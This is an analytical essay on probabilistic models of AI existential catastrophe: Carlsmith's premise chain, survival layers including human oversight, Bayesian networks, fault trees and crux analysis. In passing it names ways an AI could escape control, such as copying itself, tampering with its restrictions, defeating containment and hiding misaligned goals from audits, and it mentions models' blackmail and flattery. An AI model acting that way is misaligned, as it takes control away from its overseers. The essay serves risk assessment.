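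Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three. If it is sure to survive with all three and has a 40 percent chance when any are missing, its probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4 = 0.535, more than twice 0.225. This seems a good reply to the example, but the same question applies to Carlsmith's own chain, since AI might seize power even if one of his premises is false. He thinks his premises cover nearly all the ways AI could seize power, and doubts that more than half of the risk lies outside them.

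His broader reply was that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, we should multiply the probabilities of the parts, because merging them into one premise would hide how unlikely the story is. A good argument therefore has one premise for each separate thing to doubt. If one underlying factor drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. In Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

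The formula is a theorem of probability, so the fallacy can only be in the figures or the list of stages. Avoiding long chains doesn't remove the danger. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and makes it look too probable. This could happen with AI Impacts' ten overlapping arguments. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 produced a much more extreme multiplication of probabilities than anything in Carlsmith's report.

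### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and ask what would bring it about. They see four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
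- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has that goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues work through five outlooks. The first four columns of the table give the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

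| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Two of the paper's other numbers are wrong. It gives a chance of destruction of roughly 24 to 81 percent for someone who puts each layer's chance of success between 5 and 25 percent, but the lower end should be 32 percent (0.75⁴). It also gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. The optimist puts survival at 99.99 percent and the pessimist puts it at 34 percent, a ratio of about three.

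These results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. Their "destruction" also covers extinction, near-extinction and loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but not political rule by AI that leaves people free in their private lives. The long period matters most for oversight. A constant, independent risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of disaster over a thousand years. If the yearly risk halved every decade instead, the total would stay below about 2 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly, because AI will sometimes gain new abilities faster than safety methods improve.

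They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least about 5 percent. Their argument shifts the burden of proof to optimists, who now have to say which survival story they believe and defend it. But the calculation still makes catastrophe depend on several things all happening, the form of argument that Soares distrusted. The result also depends on the number of layers. They mention that one could add a fifth layer for other survival stories, and if that layer also had a 50 percent chance of working, the moderate optimist's figure would drop from 6.25 percent to 3.1 percent. Their case against the strong optimist is stronger, because a figure of 0.01 percent requires 90 percent confidence in each of four successive layers, all of which face serious objections.

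### Uncertain figures and uncertain dates

So far each premise has had a single probability. An entrant in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, instead accounted for disagreement about the probabilities. The entrant surveyed 42 forum readers on a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed the invention of AGI. A program then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilizations.

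Just over half of the products were below 3 percent, and a small share were very high. The essay concluded that the risk is probably below 3 percent and gave 1.6 percent as its best single estimate.

The lopsided spread follows from the method, because a single optimistic answer makes the whole product small. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer cannot raise that because no probability exceeds 100 percent.

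The estimate of 1.6 percent doesn't follow. It is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very small values a lot of weight. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 percent, but the geometric mean of odds is 0.2 percent. Some forecasters use the geometric mean to combine the opinions of equally good experts, but the essay used it to average over worlds we might live in, and for that the ordinary average is correct. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.6 percent.

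Even that figure is probably too low as a summary of the survey, because the program mixed answers from different people. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives each of six stages 10 percent and a pessimist who gives each 99 percent. Their totals are close to zero and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a program picks each answer from one or the other at random, the average product is only 2.6 percent, because nearly every run includes some of the optimist's answers. When the essay's author kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose to 17.3 percent.

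The survey is more useful for finding the premise that matters most. Simulations with low totals differed from those with high totals especially in the probability that misaligned AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. Self-described experts put this probability at about three in four, and other respondents put it at about one in two. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates for this premise were also far apart.

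The same author later entered an essay about timing in an Open Philanthropy contest. Carlsmith's chain has no dates except the 2070 deadline. In the new model, an AI catastrophe happens only if it comes before both a complete solution to alignment and any unrelated catastrophe. The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that used only medians would always put the catastrophe first. When the program drew dates at random from the survey answers, the solution sometimes came first, and the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

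The order of events clearly matters, and a plain chain leaves it out, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. Respondents who gave a low figure for the difficulty of alignment may already have been counting on somebody solving it in time, as Carlsmith did when he mentioned the fifty years available. If so, the model counts that possibility twice. It also assumes that a single discovery removes the risk completely, and it again combines different respondents' dates, although only about a fifth of respondents themselves expected the solution before the catastrophe. Part of the reduction also comes from other disasters happening first, which lowers the risk from AI but doesn't make anyone safer.

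The correction appears smaller today, based on the model's results. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution. The 6.7 percent estimate uses invention dates spread over the whole period up to 2070, so the same model gives a higher figure if AGI arrives early in that period.

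## Bayesian networks for premises that depend on each other

Carlsmith's chain works only if each figure allows for all the earlier premises, and people find that adjustment hard to make in their heads. A Bayesian network can make it for them. It is a diagram of uncertain claims in which arrows run from some claims, called parents, to the claims that depend on them. Each claim with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the claim's probability for every combination of its parents being true or false. A claim without parents has a single probability. A program can use these probabilities to calculate how likely any claim is, or several together, and recalculate everything when someone learns that one of the claims is true. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, another entry in the Future Fund's essay contest, describes such a network as "an argument map with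 some maths underpinning it".

### One cause behind three premises

Suppose a case for catastrophe has three premises, each given a probability of 0.5: developers will release AI systems with bad goals, tests will fail to reveal those goals, and nobody will manage to correct the systems afterwards. If the premises were independent, the probability that all three are true would be 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

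But all three may depend on whether alignment is hard. Let that have a probability of 0.5 too, and let each premise have a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it isn't. Each premise taken alone still comes out at 0.5. The probability that all three are true is now

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365.

That is almost three times as high, although the probability of each individual premise is unchanged. The probability that all three are false also rises to 36.5 percent, because a shared cause makes the premises more likely to be all true or all false.

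A chain of conditional probabilities gives the same answer as the network if each probability is correct. If premise 1 is true, alignment is probably hard, so the probability of premise 2 rises from 50 to 82 percent. If premises 1 and 2 are both true, the probability of premise 3 rises to 89 percent, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 0.365. Few people would arrive at 82 and 89 percent by intuition, and Yudkowsky's first complaint about multiplying stages was that people set the later probabilities too low. In the network, they have to estimate only the 0.9 and the 0.1.

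Now add a piece of evidence. Researchers try a new safety method on a model and check whether its good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. Say the method has a 60 percent chance of failing this test if alignment is hard and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If it fails, the probability that alignment is hard becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The program then passes this change on to the premises.

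| Result of the test | Alignment is hard | Each premise | All three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 50% | 36.5% |
| Failure | 75% | 70% | 54.7% |
| Success | 33% | 37% | 24.4% |

The test raises or lowers the probability of all three premises, though it isn't directly about any of them. An objection to one premise can also change the probability of the others. If a critic proved premise 1 false, the argument would fail, the probability that alignment is hard would drop to 10 percent, and the probability of each of the other two premises would drop to 18 percent. That would weaken any other argument that relied on these claims. On a map that records only attacks, the same objection would affect only premise 1.

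To use the network, both sides have to write down the 60 and 20 percent before they see the result. Nobody did this for the blackmail and flattery by existing models.

A Bayesian network needs no special kind of arrow for undercuts. In the example of the missed flight, suppose the railway cancels 20 percent of trains and the app always lists a cancelled train as cancelled. There is also a 25 percent chance that a fault makes the app list every train as cancelled. When the traveler sees the listing, she should put the chance of a cancellation at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50 percent. When she learns that the app has the fault, the listing is no longer evidence of a cancellation, and she should go back to 20 percent.

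### The size of the tables

A claim with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ entries in its table: four for two parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. The contest essay gives every entry for a network of eleven claims. Its final claim, that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, has five parents: somebody has built AGI, the AGI has misaligned goals, it can get around human control, it has enough power to cause the catastrophe, and people have an incentive to build and deploy it. Thirty of the 32 entries are zero because the essay treats the first four parents as strictly necessary. In the other two, where all four are true, the essay puts the probability of catastrophe at 95 percent with the incentive and 10 percent without it.

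The whole network has 73 entries. If any claim could depend on any other in any way, the author would have needed 2,047 separate probabilities. The number is smaller because the author left out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that readers can easily overlook.

The essay's result is a 1.68 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, or 5.32 percent if somebody has built AGI by then. Treating the five parents as independent would give about 0.5 percent. At least one link lowers the total, though. If the people deploying an AI can see that it has bad goals and could escape their control, the probability of an incentive falls to 1 percent in the essay's model.

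The result depends heavily on one weakly supported probability. The essay assigns a 20 percent chance that the world's computer systems, power stations and so on will give an AI enough means to cause a catastrophe. Since the network makes this a necessary condition, raising it to 100 percent would multiply the result by five, to about 8 percent. The author, an expert on modelling rather than AI, recommends more research on this claim. The essay's 5.6 percent chance of AGI by 2043 also looks far too low in late 2026.

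However, the essay overstates the benefit of adding detail. It starts with a 30 percent chance that AGI is feasible and an 80 percent chance that somebody builds it if it is feasible, which gives 24 percent. Then it adds a parent node, an incentive to build AGI, with a probability of 60 percent. Feasible AGI now has a 90 percent chance of being built with the incentive and a 5 percent chance without it, which lowers the total to 17 percent. The essay concludes that a hidden assumption made the first figure too high. But the new figures imply a 56 percent chance that feasible AGI is built (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05), which contradicts the original 80 percent. Adding the parent exposed this conflict but didn't show which estimate to give up.

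Modelers often use shortcuts to avoid filling in large tables. The most common is the noisy-OR, which needs only one number for each parent, the chance that it alone would cause the effect. Two parents with chances of 50 and 40 percent together give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent. The noisy-OR assumes that each cause works separately, without needing or blocking another. It would therefore suit a list of independent routes to catastrophe, but it would be badly wrong for bad goals and great power, which are dangerous mainly in combination. The contest essay's use of zeros rests on the opposite assumption, that all four conditions are necessary. That would be false if the essay overlooked even one route to catastrophe that doesn't need all four.

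### Strength as a change in belief

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford apply the same arithmetic to arguments in general. Their approach, Bayesian argumentation, defines the strength of an argument as how much it rationally changes a person's belief. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) adopts this approach partly because updating by Bayes' theorem is linked to keeping one's beliefs as accurate as possible.

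Researchers have used Bayesian networks to analyze arguments that textbooks classify as fallacies, such as the argument from ignorance: "Nobody has caught this AI model deceiving its users, so it doesn't." Suppose there is initially a 20 percent chance that the model deceives its users, and an audit clears honest models 95 percent of the time. If the audit catches 80 percent of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the chance of deception to 5 percent, so the argument is strong. If it catches 10 percent, the chance falls only to 19 percent. An attack graph would show the same arrow in both cases because the arguments have the same form.

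*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) measures an argument's strength by the logarithm of the odds it would produce in someone who started out undecided. The failed safety test was three times as probable if alignment is hard as if it isn't. The natural logarithm of this ratio, called the Bayes factor, is 1.1. These logarithms add up when the pieces of evidence are independent, so two such failures would have a strength of 2.2, or odds of nine to one. If the second failure repeated the first on an almost identical model, adding the two would count the same evidence twice.

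Under Phan Minh Dung's rules for attack and defence, an unanswered objection defeats its target, whereas in a Bayesian calculation it may lower a probability by only one or two percentage points. An argument can also gain support before anyone has answered all the objections to it. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) examines a dialogue in which an automated system raised a person's belief in an argument from 0 to 0.19 without dealing with every counterargument, which Dung's rules would not lead us to expect. The paper reproduces the change by setting belief in an argument to one minus the average belief in its attackers, so weakening only some of the attackers still raises belief in the argument.

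*Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* (2017) favors a different probabilistic measure from Hahn and Oaksford's. It keeps arguments deductive, assigns probabilities to the premises, and bases strength on the resulting lower and upper bounds for the conclusion. This is closer to what Leonard Dung's readers do when they calculate a lower bound from his five premises. The two measures can give different results. For example, an argument whose premises everyone has always believed may give its conclusion a high lower bound without changing anyone's mind.

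The Bayesian measure also handles purely logical objections badly. A perfect reasoner would already have drawn every consequence of their beliefs, so an argument without new facts would not change those beliefs and would have no strength by this measure. For example, Müller and Cannon object that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, which adds no new facts about AI. People do change their minds when they hear such objections, but Bayes' theorem gives no rule for how far they should.

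### A fault tree and a map without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used an older kind of diagram called a fault tree, familiar from nuclear safety. It starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate that one is enough. Their catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together:

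- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Müller and Cannon's hope that a very intelligent AI would become ethical belongs under the fifth condition. Barrett and Baum do not count losing control to a superintelligence as a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who does would need a different event at the top of the tree.

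They assigned no probabilities because too many were highly uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the gates, which they labelled "AND/OR?". One such gate joins safety measures built in before the AI starts improving itself with measures taken while it does. If either kind is enough, the goals become unsafe only if both fail, but if both are needed, one failure is enough. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second. At another uncertain gate, with four safety measures, the same calculation gives 6 percent or 94 percent.

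Their account of containment has the same problem, but no question mark to signal it. In one sentence, containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. The next sentence restates this as requiring the AI to take off *and* escape. A reader could overlook the inconsistency in prose, but anyone entering the tree into a program would have to choose between an OR gate and an AND gate.

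The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project covered far more of the debate. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of hypotheses and disagreements that builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team grouped the claims into modules on analogies with human intelligence, routes to human-level AI, the speed of progress afterward, goals that AI systems might acquire in training, the effects of safety research, and ways things could go wrong. An arrow from one claim to another means that information about the first should affect the probability of the second, whether or not there is a causal link from the first to the second.

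In this map, one module covers whether developers correct faults. It depends on whether AI systems accept correction, whether they hide their behavior, and how fast AI progresses. The speed of progress also affects another module, which covers whether one AI project could gain an overwhelming advantage, because faster progress would widen the leader's lead. Slow progress therefore lowers the risk through both modules, as in the example with three premises, so a critic who argues for slow progress gets credit in both.

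The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and turn the map into a working calculator, but never added those probabilities to the full map. Its structure was part of the difficulty. The team admitted that the map's logic was more all-or-nothing than they thought justified, and that it left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds with both aligned and misaligned AI. Experts would have had to accept these simplifications to give their probabilities.

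### Reviewers' estimates in the 2023 model

In 2023 the project published a much smaller model that uses numerical probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents it as an interactive web page made with Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating such models. The model is built around Carlsmith's six premises, and users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

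The median reviewer's figures implied a 9.15 percent chance of catastrophe. Some reviewers had no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. The median therefore leaves out the people who disagreed most about the structure, and they might have been far more or far less worried than the rest.

The model also fits a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers to each question and combines the curves. About a tenth of the resulting distribution lies above 17 percent, and about a twentieth above 27 percent. These are shares of a distribution fitted to the answers of a small group, although the article describes them as shares of experts.

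Another graph in the article puts the middle of the combined distribution below 1 percent, far under the reviewers' own median of 9.15. Part of the explanation is probably that the model treats a person's six answers as independent. It can pair one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about takeover, the same mixing that lowered the results of the survey of 42 forum readers. The article gives the relevant formula,

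E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is an average and the covariance is positive if people who give a high x also tend to give a high y. It concedes that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model sets them to zero anyway. So a tool meant to improve on simple multiplication repeats the mistake of the 12.5 percent, this time with people's opinions.

The model's other innovation is to combine this detailed calculation with what forecasters call the outside view, which judges a prediction by how similar predictions have fared. It uses five considerations of this kind:

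- New and more capable species often displace older ones.
- Past arguments that humanity was about to perish have not always been accurate.
- Few centuries can be the most important in history, although unusually fast growth may make this one an exception.
- Futurists have a mixed record, especially when they rely on abstract concepts.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will transform society.

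The second consideration includes "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to forecast disaster by assuming that people will do nothing to prevent it. Anyone who expects developers to correct faults as they appear could cite this bias as a general reason to distrust pessimistic forecasts.

Users rate how strongly these considerations support the case for catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and choose how much weight to give them relative to the detailed model. If a user gets 9 percent from Carlsmith's premises and 1 percent from the outside view, and gives the detailed model three times as much weight, a simple weighted average is 7 percent. Equal weights, which participants in a later workshop on the model recommended, give 5 percent.

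An average at least makes the weights visible, but it fits some of the considerations poorly. For example, the poor record of futurists is a reason to trust all detailed forecasts less, including reassuring ones, but it doesn't support any particular probability of catastrophe. The probability we should settle on depends on what we believed before seeing the forecast. A better model would make the reliability of such forecasts a parent of the premises, so that doubting it would change the probabilities of several premises at once.

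The workshop participants found faults in the detailed part too. Carlsmith's stage in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage did not fit scenarios where AI gains control legally or by quiet manipulation. His premise that alignment is hard also leaves open whether some companies will have aligned AI and use it for defence. Anyone estimating the probability of the next premise has to imagine worlds with defensive AI, early warnings, a sudden takeover or a slow one, and average across them mentally. These factors would be good candidates for separate nodes, but each added node would make the tables larger.

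### Networks for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built more detailed networks for a narrower danger, modelling nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected damage per year depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt does. They derived the probability of success from the separate steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. They took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue.

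They first estimated the damage without AI, using incident reports and case studies. Then they asked how the figures would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), calls such a score a key risk indicator, a measurement of a system's behavior that is indirect evidence of risk. When a new model gets a higher score, users can enter that score to get a new estimate.

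The model multiplies its four factors, so if AI raised each by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one scenario, discussed them and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts. In the scenario with both kinds of estimate, the models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were less alarming, and they expressed more certainty in their answers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

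*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when the risk from an AI system has become intolerable. Many companies promise extra precautions once a model gives attackers "meaningful uplift" or something similar, but two evaluators could easily interpret that phrase differently. With a network, companies could instead set a limit on the probability of a stated amount of harm. The network could also include defences such as spam filters, so that a more capable model would not automatically count as a greater danger. The paper works through the example of phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money.

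*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, states that most current models still assume their parameters are independent, which it calls "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked in this way, and a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs. Estimating all those links may add more uncertainty than it removes.

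Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent feedback. Attackers and defenders adapt to each other, for example, and a frightening AI incident might lead to regulation that slows AI and prevents further incidents. Modelers can represent this feedback by giving each year its own set of nodes, so that an incident in 2027 affects regulation in 2028, which affects AI in 2029. But they then have to estimate many more probabilities.

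The workshop's most practical suggestion was to maintain several models with different structures. Two models might disagree greatly about the expected damage and still rank precautions in the same order. That ranking may be enough to choose between precautions, but not to decide whether a system is safe to release. Most models cover only the scenarios their builders thought of, so participants suspected that many estimates are lower bounds.

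### Why narrow risks are easier to model

Cyberattacks are common, so modelers can start from real incidents. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal with little technical skill had used its AI to extort 17 organizations in a month. The standard catalogue of attack steps also gives them a structure that most specialists already accept. Modelers can test parts of a Bayesian network by experiment, for example by giving novices an AI model and measuring how much better they become at hacking. The harm is mostly financial, so the parties at least agree on what they are adding up.

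Loss of control to AI has no such record and no agreed catalogue of steps. Carlsmith's reviewers did not all accept his division of the argument into six premises, and Barrett and Baum could not choose between AND and OR. Better estimates for the tables don't help much without agreement on the structure.

The Analytica article gives an encouraging example from another field. Oil companies, environmentalists, fishermen and government agencies disagreed for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After modelers turned the discussion to specific assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of 22 organizations supported the same plan. But those organizations were choosing among options they could list for a known set of structures, whereas people who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about what the future systems will be.

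Even the narrow models lack good data. Companies report attacks inconsistently and rarely record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attacks would look like without it, a comparison they need to estimate the extra risk. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against outcomes, so modelers have to use weaker checks that a wrong model can still pass, such as whether the result changes wildly when one input changes slightly.

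### Whether a model of extinction can be informative

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suspect a more fundamental problem than missing data. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true and ask what a formal model would need to contain before we could learn anything from it about the argument for the hypothesis.

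Their analogy is a rocket aimed straight at the Moon. A skeptic says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can test this argument without being accurate, but it has to include the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time. A model with a stationary Moon would show a hit whether or not the skeptic is right.

They apply the same reasoning to AI. The argument is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with slightly wrong goals has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, that humans depend on those surroundings, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. A model that could test all this would need to meet these conditions:

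- "Human" and "harm" are not basic building blocks, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- The AI has at least one realistic way around its restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using possibilities its designers did not foresee.
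- The modelers have made some attempt to match reality.

A rigorous proof also requires that an outstanding team of experts be able to find a strategy for the AI and show that it is close to the best possible. Experts can do this for simple games, but those games fail the other conditions. Nobody could do it for the real world, which meets them. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so perhaps no model that meets them all is simple enough to study. In that case, the risk might be real even though current scientific methods are unable to detect it.

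By this standard, none of the networks for AI catastrophe is informative about the underlying argument. A node labelled "the AI has misaligned goals" takes as basic what the first condition requires a model to explain. This criticism seems right, and it limits how such networks can be used. They can show that someone's judgments contradict each other, or which judgment most affects the total, but the judgments about goals and power have to come from somewhere else.

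But "invisible" is too strong. Kovarik and colleagues allow that a model which fails only the last condition could be useful for experiments. An experiment can also address one step of the argument at a time. To find out whether AI systems get around restrictions, researchers need a setting with restrictions, but it doesn't need to represent extinction. Because the argument needs all its steps, strong evidence against one would weaken the whole. However, a result from a small test environment may not hold for much more powerful systems. A Bayesian network is a reasonable way to combine such partial results, provided somebody estimates how well each one applies to those systems.

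The hypothesis is also about unlimited optimization, so proving it would not establish how much optimization is dangerous or whether anybody will build a system that powerful. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know what that model can do, which is a much easier question. The rocket analogy also allows for progress, since Kovarik and colleagues set the argument before anyone has invented calculus. The two people arguing could not compute the rocket's path, but they could watch the Moon for a few nights and see that it moves.

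## Comparing two people's maps to find where they disagree

A Bayesian network can show which of a person's judgments most affects their final probability. If two people, A and B, put their probabilities into the same structure, it can also show which judgment makes their conclusions differ. We replace A's probability for one claim with B's, leave A's other probabilities unchanged, and call the claim a crux if A's final probability changes a lot.

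### The crux calculation

Suppose A and B agree that the case has two steps: powerful AI systems will have bad goals, and systems with bad goals will permanently take control. A gives the first step a probability of 80 percent and the second 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. B gives them 50 and 4 percent, which multiply to 2 percent.

A and B disagree substantially on both steps, but the second is the crux. They differ by 30 points on the first step, whether AI will have bad goals, and by 46 points on the second. If A adopts B's figure for the first step, A's conclusion falls only to 25 percent, and A would still be very worried. If A adopts B's figure for the second step instead, A's conclusion falls to 3.2 percent.

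Agreeing on one step can also widen the gap between two people's conclusions. Now suppose A gives the two steps 40 and 90 percent, which multiply to 36 percent, and B gives them 80 and 10 percent, which multiply to 8 percent. If B persuades A that the first step deserves 80 percent, A's conclusion rises to 72 percent and the gap grows from 28 points to 64. It grows because A's greater optimism about goals had partly offset A's much greater pessimism about control.

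| Change of mind | First pair (A 40%, B 2%) | Second pair (A 36%, B 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts B's first figure | A at 25%, gap 23 points | A at 72%, gap 64 points |
| A adopts B's second figure | A at 3.2%, gap 1.2 points | A at 4%, gap 4 points |
| B adopts A's first figure | B at 3.2%, gap 36.8 points | B at 4%, gap 32 points |
| B adopts A's second figure | B at 25%, gap 15 points | B at 72%, gap 36 points |

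In the second pair, three of the four possible agreements widen the gap. People who settle the easy points first may therefore end up further apart, even as they agree on more points.

The calculation also works on real figures. Soares gave probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's premises, which multiply to 69 percent, while Carlsmith's own multiply to 5.1 percent. The largest crux is premise 5, that the AI's power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone. Using Soares's figure for it raises Carlsmith's result to 12 percent, and using Carlsmith's figure lowers Soares's to 29 percent. Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, is a close second. Adopting Soares's figures for both premises would raise Carlsmith's result to only 27 percent, because the smaller differences on the other four premises also multiply.

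The calculation holds the other figures fixed, so it understates the importance of any belief that underlies several premises, such as the belief that alignment is hard.

### A diagram for specialists and a tree for everyone

In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of hypotheses that divide people in their field. One is whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals or like a collection of specialized services. Arrows lead from the possible answers to further hypotheses, scenarios and the kinds of research that would then make sense. The diagram has no probabilities, and its arrows stand for evidence, which readers may reject, rather than strict implication.

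Cottier and Shah left out claims that were uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the claim that a very intelligent system could have any goal. This keeps the diagram focused on what specialists dispute, but leaves no place for Müller and Cannon's objection.

A newer project tries to include everyone. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, published in May 2026, Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues present an interactive tree that they made at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research projects. They wanted "worldview independence", a structure that people can accept whatever they believe about AI. They decided that every part of it had to be a mathematical statement, since people agree on little else. The tree therefore uses the same arithmetic as the example of the missed flight, splitting the possibilities in two and weighting the chance of disaster in each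 half by its probability. It makes four such splits:

- AI makes the danger worse, or it doesn't.
- If it does, most of the danger comes from a single AI, or from several.
- If it comes from a single AI, that AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, or it has none.
- If it has such a model, it expects the danger to come about, or it doesn't.

These splits produce five kinds of world. Users give nine numbers in all, a probability for each split and a chance of disaster in each kind of world. They also choose the disaster and the time period, for example an existential catastrophe within 30 years.

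The sensitivity feature calculates how much the total changes when one number changes slightly. Take only the first split, and suppose a user gives a 70 percent probability to worlds where AI makes things worse, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in them and 2 percent elsewhere. The total is 14.6 percent. Raising the 20 percent by one percentage point adds 0.7 points to the total, while raising the 70 percent by one point adds only 0.18. This user should think harder about the 20 percent estimate than about the 70 percent one.

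The crux feature makes the same swaps as the table above and draws the bar to the left when agreeing on an estimate would widen the gap between the two people's totals. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, A puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the danger comes from several AIs, and B puts it at 15 percent. Adopting B's figure would raise A's total by 2.2 points, and adopting A's would lower B's total by 2.4. Since the two figures differ by 5 points, A must put the probability that the danger comes from several AIs at 44 percent, and B must put it at 48 percent. The two therefore nearly agree on how likely that scenario is.

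The site also has preset worldviews of prominent people. These are AI-generated estimates inspired by public statements, and the people have not endorsed them. A crux between a user and a preset therefore shows where the user differs from a language model's estimate of that person's views.

While building the tree, its makers noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster. When they separated out the cases where it wouldn't, they came to think it much more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI would cause a catastrophe by mistake. They compare people who doubt this to a chimpanzee who thinks that animals clever enough to reach the Moon would never be foolish enough to change their own planet's climate.

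### What the tree leaves out

One reader liked the exercise but thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of the catastrophe. The same reader wanted it to include other questions: whether AI will take off slowly or fast, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will start to take the risk of extinction seriously. Another reader's estimate depended mostly on how hard alignment is and whether countries would agree to a strong enough ban.

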